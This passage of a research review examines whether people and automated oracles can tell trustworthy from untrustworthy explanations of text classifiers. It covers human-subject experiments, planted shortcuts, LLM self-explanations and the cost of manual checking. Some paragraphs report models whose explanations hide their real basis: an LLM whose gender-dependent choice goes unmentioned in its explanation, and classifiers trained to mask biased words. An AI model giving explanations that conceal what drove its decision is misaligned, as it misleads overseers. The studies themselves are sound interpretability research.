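Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, repeated the test in which people choose between two classifiers, but made the worse classifier's fault less obvious. They used Amazon reviews and the abstracts of computer science, mathematics and physics papers. For the reviews, they stopped training the worse classifier after one pass through the data instead of eight. For the abstracts, they trained it on only one narrow topic from each subject. On a measure that combines false alarms and misses, the better classifier scored 0.90 on the reviews and 0.94 on the abstracts, while the worse one scored 0.81 and 0.85.

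Each question showed a text that both classifiers had labeled the same way and highlighted up to three important words or phrases for each classifier. Participants chose the more reasonable classifier and said whether they were confident. A confident correct answer scored 1, an unsure correct answer 0.5, and no preference 0, while wrong answers received negative scores. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing the highlights, two of them random. For the reviews, they recruited 367 crowd workers and averaged three answers to each question. For the abstracts, they used 121 students and graduates in related subjects, with one person answering each question.

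In another task, people saw only the highlighted words and guessed the class. They scored points for matching the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong.

| Task | LIME | Best of the nine | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better classifier, reviews | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Choose the better classifier, abstracts | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted class, reviews | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
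| Guess the predicted class, abstracts | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

On the reviews, no method helped people choose the better classifier more than random highlights did. LIME conveyed the predicted class very well but did not help people tell which classifier was worse. It conveyed wrong predictions almost as well, scoring 0.64 on both datasets, so a list of words can make a false label convincing.

One reason these workers failed where Ribeiro and colleagues' workers succeeded is that an undertrained classifier has not necessarily learned a shortcut. It may use roughly the right words with slightly wrong weights, so a worker might find nothing wrong with the three highlighted words. Workers also saw one text per question instead of six. The narrowly trained classifier was more like a real case of bad reasons, and on texts that both classifiers labelled correctly, the best method scored 0.24,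 which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

*Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) measured how often people accept a bad explanation of a single prediction. Rahimi and Jain classified ten product and restaurant reviews with a neural network that was 95% accurate on its test set. The real explanations, for five of the reviews, highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. The fake ones, for the other five, highlighted random words outside the top five. Then 56 people judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the predicted sentiment.

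| Highlighted words | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 80% | 20% |
| Random | 52% | 48% |

By the measures used for automated oracles, these judges had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 48%. Their G-mean was 0.62, about what a simple confidence threshold scored on hate speech, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The experiment had only ten texts, and some random highlights may have landed on words that did suggest the sentiment. The judges could also read the whole review, so some may have accepted the label and paid little attention to the highlights.

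If other judges miss bad reasons this often, published shares of untrustworthy predictions are too low. In the newest part of Tung and colleagues' benchmark, trained annotators rejected 19 of 245 explanations, or 8%. If all 19 rejections were right but the annotators caught only 48% of the bad reasons, the true share would be about 16%. Trained annotators may well be better than Rahimi and Jain's volunteers, but nobody has published their miss rate. The annotators wrongly rejected at most 8% of the explanations, because they rejected only 8% in total.

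Newer explanations are often written text. In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to judge 100 hate speech classifications. Each classification appeared in four versions: the label alone, an explanation by a GPT language model, a GPT explanation that took account of the classifier's label, and one that also used SHAP word scores. Participants rated each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which gave 9,600 ratings.

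The thesis's participants rated all the written explanations above the bare label. When the classification was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was right. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness. But that measure relied on the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked, which show what people thought rather than what the classifier did, so the missing correlation is weak evidence that people cannot recognise an unfaithful explanation. The finding about trust in wrong classifications does not depend on this measure, but it comes from only eight people.

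### Why judges pass bad reasons

**Reviewers do not know what to look for.** People did best when the fault was glaring or when someone had warned them about it. Without a warning, a reviewer has to recognise a shortcut from a few words, and may see it only in some of the texts. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also compared heat maps by computer and found that maps from a faulty classifier often gave no clear sign of the fault on images without the shortcut. Even a careful reviewer who saw only such images would have little chance of finding the fault.

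Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some highlighted words think of ways the words could justify the label. They did not test this, but it fits with belief bias, the tendency to accept a weak argument because its conclusion is believable. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) examined belief bias in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. Adding models of varying quality and deliberately misleading questions changed which explanation method appeared to work better. An experiment with only one good model can therefore favour the wrong method, because people can rely on what they already believe.

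Belief bias is a particular danger when every label is correct. Cho and colleagues' judges had to pick the right class before they saw the explanation, so they were already committed to the conclusion that the highlighted words were supposed to support. Nobody has compared verdicts with and without this first step.

**Judges go along with the classifier.** In a third task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people a prediction that the classifier was unsure of, with its probability and some words for and against it, but not the text itself. People then guessed the true class. Even when the words were random, the average score on reviews was 0.53 if the classifier was right and −0.43 if it was wrong, as one would expect if most people repeated its answer. Repeating it was reasonable, since they had little else to go on. Better explanations did not help much, and every explanation method had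 a negative score when the classifier was wrong.

An explanation may also affect people simply by being there. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a large experiment that included placebo explanations. They found that importance scores helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

**Judges misread the scores.** In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 how important a word had been to a model. The shade behind each word already showed its importance, so workers only had to report what they saw. The researchers assigned the shades at random to separate their effect from that of the words. The 7,500 ratings also depended on each word's length, capitalization, position and sentiment.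 Workers rated short words lower, for example, which could lead a judge to overlook a shortcut like "Re". Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

Human judges also get tired, though none of these experiments measured fatigue directly. Schuff and colleagues found that ratings changed over a session of 150 sentences, but this could come from practice as well as tiredness. They placed three attention checks in the last two-thirds of the session. One worker failed all three and was replaced, and everyone else passed them all, so most people can evidently stay attentive for that long. Ledel and Herbold's raters had a much larger job, with 3,090 issues to read.

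### How written arguments change people's ratings

People are more likely to accept a bad reason when it comes with a written explanation, because the explanation connects the words to the label for them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such arguments can change people's minds, using everyday questions rather than classifiers. Each of the 100 questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, had one correct answer and one wrong one. The language model GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. For each combination of answer and argument, five people rated how likely the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

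Each cell in the table has two figures, one for each collection of questions. Each figure shows the change in the average rating compared with an earlier study that had no arguments.

| | Argument for the answer | Argument against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | +0.47 and +0.45 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Correct answers | −0.26 and −0.44 | −1.39 and −1.08 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers look better but correct ones look worse. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may think it is merely plausible. If the same happens with classifiers, written explanations could make judges more lenient towards bad reasons and more critical of good ones. Nobody has tested this, and judging an answer is different from judging a reason for a label. But the questions required only common sense, so lack of expertise can't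 explain why people were so easily swayed.

### What a majority vote can fix

A majority vote among several judges, rather than one judge's verdict, will correct many mistakes if the judges make them independently. The table shows what would happen with five independent judges. Its last two rows are based on the error rates from Rahimi and Jain's experiment and the assumption that every explanation is equally hard to judge.

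| Task | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasons, with fairly good judges | 70% | 84% |
| Genuine highlights | 80% | 95% |
| Random highlights | 48% | 47% |

Voting would reduce false rejections from 20% to 5% but slightly increase false passes. A vote strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so it helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's workers had almost no tendency when they chose between classifiers for the reviews. Their agreement score was 0.05, barely above chance, and averaging three of their answers did not produce a useful result.

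Judges see the same text and tend to be misled by the same things, so in practice their mistakes are not independent. Suppose that half of all bad reasons are obvious, and each judge catches 90% of them, while the other half look plausible, and each judge catches 10% of them. A single judge catches 50% overall. A majority vote of five judges catches 99% of the obvious ones and 1% of the plausible ones, which is still 50% overall, so the extra judges only make the verdicts look more certain. Schuff and colleagues' workers shared a tendency to underrate short words, and Palta and colleagues' arguments moved the average of five people's ratings, so neither bias would disappear in a vote.

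It would be better to use some of the extra judgements on explanations known to be bad, mixed in with the real ones, as Rahimi and Jain did. This would show how many bad reasons the judges were accepting, though it would not correct their mistakes. The fakes would have to resemble real shortcuts, because a judge who catches random words might still miss "Netcom".

Annotators can sometimes disagree without either side being wrong, and a majority vote then only chooses one view. Muscato and colleagues cite a HateXplain post that calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot", so a majority vote leaves it out of the explanation. A classifier that relied on "idiot" would lose credit for it, even though the word is a good reason to call the post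 offensive.

Such differences are common in that collection. Muscato and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' markings by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. The overlap was 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for the Brazilian comments. The researchers propose scoring each word by how many annotators marked it, instead of recording a single yes or no. This preserves the minority's view, but a developer who needs a pass or fail verdict still has to decide how many annotators are enough.

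## When the explanation misdescribes the classifier

Even a judge who assesses every explanation correctly would still sometimes reach the wrong verdict about the classifier, because the judge sees only the explanation. Suppose a classifier correctly labels two short newsgroup messages as atheism, and a developer explains both labels by word omission. The numbers in this example are invented.

- One message contains "Posting", "Host" and "belief". Either header word is enough to bring the probability to 0.97, and "belief" adds 0.02.
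- The other contains "atheist", "atheism" and "the". Either "atheist" or "atheism" is enough to bring it to 0.97, and "the" adds 0.02.

| Real basis for the label | Scores in the explanation | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Posting" or "Host" | belief 0.02, Posting 0, Host 0 | Trustworthy (wrong) |
| "atheist" or "atheism" | the 0.02, atheist 0, atheism 0 | Untrustworthy (wrong) |

Omission removes one word at a time, so when either of two words is enough to produce the prediction, it detects neither. As a result, a word that hardly matters tops both lists. LIME would avoid this error, but every method has weaknesses.

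Some explanation methods favour certain words or positions even when the classifier has learned nothing. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 items, such as random strings of full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so the classifiers did no better than chance. Without any bias, the highest score should have been equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. But on ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Some of this bias may come from the classifiers, but the methods gave different results for the same classifier, so at least some of it came from the methods. If a full stop gets the highest score in a real text, the judge cannot tell whether the classifier relied on it.

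### Reliability measures from images

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge heat maps and also measured the maps' reliability by computer. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds. Some training images contained a planted signal that indicated one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

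Each measure is the similarity between two heat maps:

- **Known signal:** the faulty classifier's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the faulty and sound classifiers' maps of an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because a developer who inspects only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** the two classifiers' maps of an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound classifier then looks faulty. A variant compares the sound classifier's map with the ideal one.

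Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag across all three tasks. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

| Measure | Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
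| Known signal | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.81 |

The maps usually marked the tag when the faulty classifier relied on it, but they also marked it for the sound classifier, which did not. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the sound classifier (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A tag that stands out in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and every method did poorly on it.

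Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot conclusively detect a signal nobody suspects. Three of the four methods did better than that conclusion suggests. Their cause-for-concern scores indicate roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the faulty classifier's maps did look different from a sound classifier's. But a developer rarely has a sound copy of the classifier to compare with, and a different map may not look suspicious.

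Word lists differ from heat maps here. If a message does not contain "Posting", its explanation cannot list the word, but the classifier cannot have relied on it for that message either. The cause-for-concern problem therefore affects verdicts on a whole classifier more than verdicts on a single prediction.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a similar test on text, as follows.

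1. Invent one or more words that do not occur in the dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the invented words at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that follow the rule. The classifier trained on the enlarged dataset should get nearly all of them right and the other should get half, which shows that the invented words decide the label.
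5. Explain the predictions of the classifier that learned the rule, and check whether the invented words come first.

They tried three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one invented word indicates the label. In the second, that word counts only if another invented word is also present. In the third, the order of two invented words determines the label. The score is the share of top places that the invented words occupy, counting only the top place for the simplest rule and the top two for the others. The table shows the results for BERT on short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

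| Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, best overall setting | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Gradients, average of the slopes | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.41 to 0.44 |

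The top and bottom rows use the same slopes and differ only in how they combine those slopes into one score per word. With averaging, a longer list would not have helped much. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go down more than 40 places on average to find a single planted word.

The ranking of methods also depends on the classifier. On an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, multiplying gradients by the input found all the single-word shortcuts, while the vector-length method scored only 0.37 on one of the three datasets. So a developer cannot assume that a method that works on one classifier will work on another.

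Bastings and colleagues also give an example without a planted word. In one film-review sentence, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score, two others (including LIME) gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score. A judge checking whether the classifier relied on names would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the method.

These planted rules were never wrong, which makes them easier to learn than most real shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a rarer shortcut by inserting one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. Replacing the original name in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%.

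Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores each explanation method gave to the planted name and to random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two about as well as a new method they had designed for the purpose, although the new method's scores were further apart, which made it easier to set a threshold. Integrated gradients did worse. This is encouraging for LIME, but the planted name can score higher than a random name and still not be among the few words a judge would see.

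### The same predictions with different explanations

The choice of explanation method also affects automated verdicts. Tung and colleagues' oracle compares the importance of words related and unrelated to the class, and they ran it with three explanation methods. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity they published.

| Predictions | Method | Oracle's accuracy | Oracle called trustworthy | Reference labels called trustworthy |
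|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health posts (CAMS) | LIME | 0.878 | 67% | 62% |
| | Word omission | 0.735 | 40% | 53% |
| | Gradients | 0.539 | 46% | 82% |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | LIME | 0.933 | 90% | 91% |
| | Word omission | 0.855 | 84% | 87% |
| | Gradients | 0.684 | 26% | 25% |

With LIME, the oracle called 90% of the hate-speech predictions trustworthy, and with gradients only 26%. The classifier and the texts were the same.

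The reference labels changed along with the explanation method, so the accuracy column alone doesn't show that LIME is the best method. Both sets of labels depend on how many of the explanation's words people had marked, so a different explanation could produce a different label. The benchmark's untrustworthy shares, 38% for the mental-health posts and 9% for hate speech, are based on LIME. With gradients they would have been 18% and 75%.

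The lower accuracy with gradients could therefore mean that the oracle works poorly on those lists, that the labels are worse, or both. The comparison also doesn't test faithfulness. Suppose a method ignored the classifier and always listed the words a person would mark. Every prediction would look trustworthy, and an oracle that accepted such words would have excellent accuracy.

Researchers sometimes choose a method in much the same way. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) calls integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it compares, partly because the words marked as important were intuitive and matched the sentiment. But Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients often missed the words that decided BERT's label. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which LIME, SHAP and gradient methods gave substantially different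 scores for the same model, and practitioners had no reliable way to settle the disagreement.

### What a list of words cannot express

Even a list with perfectly accurate scores doesn't show how the classifier combines the words. In the ordered-pair test, one order of the two invented words meant one label and the reverse order meant the other. Such a list would put the same two words at the top in both cases, so a reader could not tell that the order mattered. LIME cannot detect the effect of order either, because it creates its variants only by deleting words.

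Negation can make a sound prediction look senseless. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1 and "not" alone 0.5. If each word is scored by how much this probability falls when the word is omitted, "not" scores 0.7 and "bad" scores 0.3. The scores are right, but a judge who sees "bad" listed as a reason for a positive label may well reject the prediction.

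An explanation that lists single words can also hide a shortcut that depends on a combination of words. Bastings and colleagues mention film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The explanation might list "3", "out" and "10" separately, and a judge might take them for noise.

Other shortcuts are patterns across words, such as how many words two sentences share. Ravuru and Srivastava examined classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the overlap from pairs that shared more than two words, the probability of "entailment" fell by an average of 15 percentage points. Part of that fall may be legitimate, since removing shared words can change the meaning. In an explanation that lists words, each shared word would look like reasonable evidence, although the classifier might only be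 responding to the number of matches.

They also found that the length of the second sentence was associated with the label "neutral". Deleting one word barely changes the length, so no word would get a high score for it. Bastings and colleagues left such patterns out of their test because they doubted a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

### Classifiers that explain themselves in prose

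Developers increasingly classify texts by giving a general-purpose language model the text and a list of classes. The model can then write an explanation of its own label, which could in principle mention word order, negation or length. Generating this explanation also takes much less compute than LIME, which would have to run a very large model thousands of times for each text.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people find these explanations convincing partly because developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text, and partly because the models tend to agree with their users. Neither makes an explanation more faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its label, and that asking for an explanation can change the label.

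*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) studied the explanations that the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for film reviews, news stories and short encyclopedia entries. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same data to find the words that predicted each label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the words that supported its label when the label was correct, and more of the words that contradicted it when the label was wrong. These words were identified using other classifiers, so the result does not show that DeepSeek-R1 relied on them. But it suggests that the explanations are most plausible for correct predictions, which are the only ones a trustworthiness oracle checks.

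Faithfulness is harder to test. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three forms of explanation that researchers can check by running the model again: a list of the important words, a copy of the text with those words blanked out, and a rewrite that should change the label. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested rewrites by ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs. They counted an explanation as faithful if the model gave the rewritten text a different label. Each doubling in model size raised the share of faithful explanations by about 12 percentage points.

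In one version of the test, the model was prompted to identify its reasons before rewriting the text. This made its explanations more plausible, since its edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked, but less faithful, since the edits changed the label less often.

A label that changes when a word is replaced is only limited evidence that the classifier relied on that word. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" might change a film review's label even if the model had originally relied on the director's name.

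Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a stricter test: whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about records written out as text, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a record that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is

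normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models have no access to their own process.

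But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A judge who read only the original explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

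Faithfulness improved with size among the smaller models, as in Kalyvas and colleagues' experiment, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. A developer therefore cannot rely on a larger model to give faithful explanations.

### Faithful enough to find common shortcuts

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations only need to be faithful enough for the task. For someone looking for faults, the task may just be to notice a header or a director's name. LIME and the vector-length version of gradients were almost perfect at finding a single planted word on BERT.

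There is similar evidence for real words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, replaced words for one race, gender or religion with words for another in online comments, and measured how much hate-speech classifiers' probabilities changed. With the best explanation methods, the identity words generally had high importance scores in the predictions that changed most. Word omission worked best for BERT, and gradient-based scores that use the vector's length worked best for Qwen3-4B, a prompted language model. Explanations that language models wrote in prose were less reliable for finding this bias.

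How well a method flagged individual predictions did not depend on its score in general tests of faithfulness, which supports judging explanations by the task. But the same scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. A method can therefore be good enough to flag individual predictions but not to approve a classifier.

This defence also doesn't cover a classifier built to deceive. Wang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to give sensitive words low importance scores while remaining biased.

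The defence works better for suspicious lists than for reassuring ones, because a developer can check a suspicious list by deleting the suspect word and rerunning the classifier. But the developer can also plant several kinds of shortcut in a copy of their training data, as Bastings and colleagues did, and measure how often their chosen explanation method misses them. A program can do this without human judges, although the result applies only to the kinds of shortcut the developer thought to plant.

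## Which checks outgrow human labour and which do not

Tung and colleagues call manual validation "not scalable" three times and cite only the survey by Ye and colleagues for this claim. In a list of challenges for future research, Ye and colleagues write that researchers often use human annotation to identify spurious correlations, and that "this is not a scalable approach". That is their only sentence on the matter, and they give no times, costs or volumes. They are also discussing how to find spurious patterns in a dataset, rather than how to judge explanations of a classifier's predictions. They add that annotators may miss patterns people cannot perceive, which hiring more annotators would not fix. Cho and colleagues had already called manual judgement infeasible for many predictions, also without a measurement.

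The claim may still be true, depending on what the developer wants to know. Suppose that one judgement takes 30 seconds, the low end of the plausible range for a direct verdict, and that 6% of a classifier's correct predictions are untrustworthy. In Tung and colleagues' benchmark, that share ranges from 2% to 38%.

### Estimating a share

A developer who wants to know what share of one classifier's correct predictions is untrustworthy does not need a verdict on all of them. As in an opinion poll, a random sample is enough. Its size is

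*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the share, *E* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. With a share of 6% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* is 542. The total number of predictions does not appear in the formula, so 542 verdicts are enough whether the classifier makes ten thousand predictions a day or a billion. A share of 38% would need 2,263 verdicts, and no share needs more than 2,401.

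In Tung and colleagues' study, each usable verdict took about 12 annotations. At that rate, 542 verdicts would take about 6,600 annotations, or 55 to 277 hours at 30 seconds to two and a half minutes each. That is a lot of work, but the developer does it only once. The study's 245 verdicts in effect provide an estimate of this kind from a smaller sample, putting the untrustworthy share at 8%, give or take 3 points, for six classifiers taken together.

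The margin of error accounts only for chance in which predictions are sampled, not for the judges' mistakes. Suppose the judges catch 80% of bad reasons and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. They will reject 14.2% of the predictions (4.8% rightly and 9.4% wrongly), more than twice the true share of 6%. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this overestimate.

A developer who knows the judges' error rates can correct for them:

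true share = (share rejected − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

This gives 6% again. But dividing by 0.70 also magnifies the sampling error, so a margin of 2 points now takes about 2,390 verdicts. The developer also has to measure the error rates, for example by mixing in explanations known to be bad. The total work is several times the amount implied by the simple formula, but it still doesn't grow with the number of predictions.

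### Judging every prediction

Getting a verdict on each prediction before acting on it takes far more labour. If a spam filter labels a million emails a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each explanation, reading them all takes about 8,300 hours a day. That is more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts, and at $12 an hour they would cost $100,000 a day.

Computing the explanations is the easier part. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. At that speed, 35 laptops running continuously could explain a million predictions a day. A large neural network would need far more computing.

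People can keep up at low volumes. An office that classifies 200 documents a day would need 100 minutes of reading, which may be reasonable if each label affects someone's benefits or medical care.

### Finding rare shortcuts

If a shortcut decides a share *p* of the correct predictions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen explanations contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one example, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The table also shows how many explanations the judges must read if they recognise only some of the examples. The last column uses 48%, the rate at which Rahimi and Jain's judges rejected random highlights.

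| Share of predictions the shortcut decides | Judges catch every example | Judges catch 80% | Judges catch 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 623 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 6,240 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 62,410 |

Volume is missing from this formula too, but it affects which shortcuts are worth finding. Suppose a developer cares about any shortcut that decides at least 100 predictions a day. If the classifier makes 10,000 correct predictions a day, 100 is 1% of them, and reading 299 explanations takes two and a half hours. If it makes a million, 100 is only 0.01%, and the reading takes about 250 hours.

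A judge who correctly rejects the one explanation that reveals a shortcut may still not recognise the shortcut. Judges who wrongly reject 10% of good reasons will reject about 30 of the 299 explanations by mistake, and the real example will be mixed in with these. A word that appeared in more than one rejected explanation would be easier to notice, but judges would need to check 473 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut at least twice if it appears in 1% of them.

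The last two columns also assume that the judges have an independent chance of catching the shortcut each time they see it. If the shortcut looks plausible, as "netcom" did for cryptography, they may accept it every time, however many explanations they read.

### Repeating the work

An estimate applies to one version of a classifier and one source of texts. At Tung and colleagues' rate, a developer who retrains every week and wants 542 new verdicts each time would need 2,900 to 14,400 hours of labour a year, compared with 55 to 277 hours for a developer who retrains once a year.

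Comparing two versions of a classifier takes more verdicts than estimating the share for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, a developer needs about 2,550 verdicts on each version, if the two samples are separate. Breaking the results down by class also multiplies the work. Estimating the share to within 2 points for each of the twenty subjects in the full newsgroup collection would take 10,840 verdicts in total if the share is 6%.

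Tung and colleagues want trustworthiness oracles to run as part of continuous integration, in which software is tested automatically whenever someone changes it. These teams may make several changes a day, and people could not read hundreds of explanations after each one. The complaint that manual validation does not scale is justified for this use.

### When most rejections are wrong

If untrustworthy predictions are rare, most of the predictions that judges reject can be trustworthy, even when the judges are usually right. The table applies the same assumed rates (80% of bad reasons caught, 10% of good ones rejected) to 1,000 predictions.

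| Untrustworthy share | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 6% | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| 13% | 104 | 87 | 54% |
| 38% | 304 | 62 | 83% |

At a share of 6%, a developer who investigates every rejection will waste about two investigations for each real fault. With the error rates of Rahimi and Jain's judges, only 13% of rejections would be correct. The assumed 10% is too high for Tung and colleagues' annotators, who rejected 8% of all explanations.

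A developer who knows the error rates can correct the estimated share of bad explanations, but still can't tell which rejections are wrong. A second judge could reread the 142 rejected explanations with little extra work. If the two judges made their mistakes independently, 80% of the explanations that both rejected would be bad, but both would reject only 64% of the bad ones. In practice the same words tend to mislead both judges, so the second reading would help less.

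Acceptances are more reliable. If 6% of predictions are untrustworthy, only 12 of the 858 accepted predictions would be untrustworthy. But the developer would have been right on 94% of predictions by accepting them all without reading anything.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues expected readers to run out of time or patience, so they designed submodular pick, a method for choosing a few explanations that represent a whole classifier. The developer sets a budget, *B*, for the number of explanations a person will read, and a program chooses which ones to show.

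1. Explain the prediction for every text in the collection.
2. For each word, add up the sizes of its scores across all the texts and take the square root. The result is the word's overall importance.
3. Choose the text whose explanation has the greatest total importance, counting each word in it once.
4. Choose the text that adds the most importance from words the reader has not yet seen, and repeat until there are *B* texts.

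Finding the best set would take too long on a large collection, but this shortcut always covers at least 63% as much importance as the best set. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it with simulated readers who had to choose the better of two random forests. The readers chose correctly more often with the selected texts than with random ones, and the advantage was largest when they saw only a few texts.

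The method can miss rare shortcuts because it gives more weight to words that explain many predictions. Suppose a header word has a score of 0.5 in ten texts, while an ordinary word has a score of 0.1 in 2,000. The header word determines the predictions for its ten texts, but its importance is only √5, or about 2.2, compared with √200, or about 14, for the ordinary word. A reader who checks only a few texts may never see the header word. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, the two texts chosen from five leave out one of the five words.

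The chosen texts are not a random sample either, so a reader who rejects three explanations out of ten cannot conclude that 30% of the classifier's predictions are untrustworthy.

### Sorting explanations into groups

Another way to save labour is to have a computer group similar explanations, so a person can judge each group once. SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), a method from 2019, does this for images. It produces a heat map for every prediction and looks for clusters of similar maps. If a classifier recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, the two kinds of heat map should form separate clusters.

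In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried SpRAy on nine versions of five image datasets. In eight of them, they arranged 1,000 images so that an irrelevant feature, such as a bold watermark, nearly always occurred with the same class. Each affected class had only ten exceptions. SpRAy had to separate the images with the feature from those without it.

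SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the irrelevant feature was the brightness of the background. On photographs of faces, it put 30 unsmiling people in the group with bold watermarks, but only six of them belonged there. It found no usable groups when the irrelevant feature was the person's gender.

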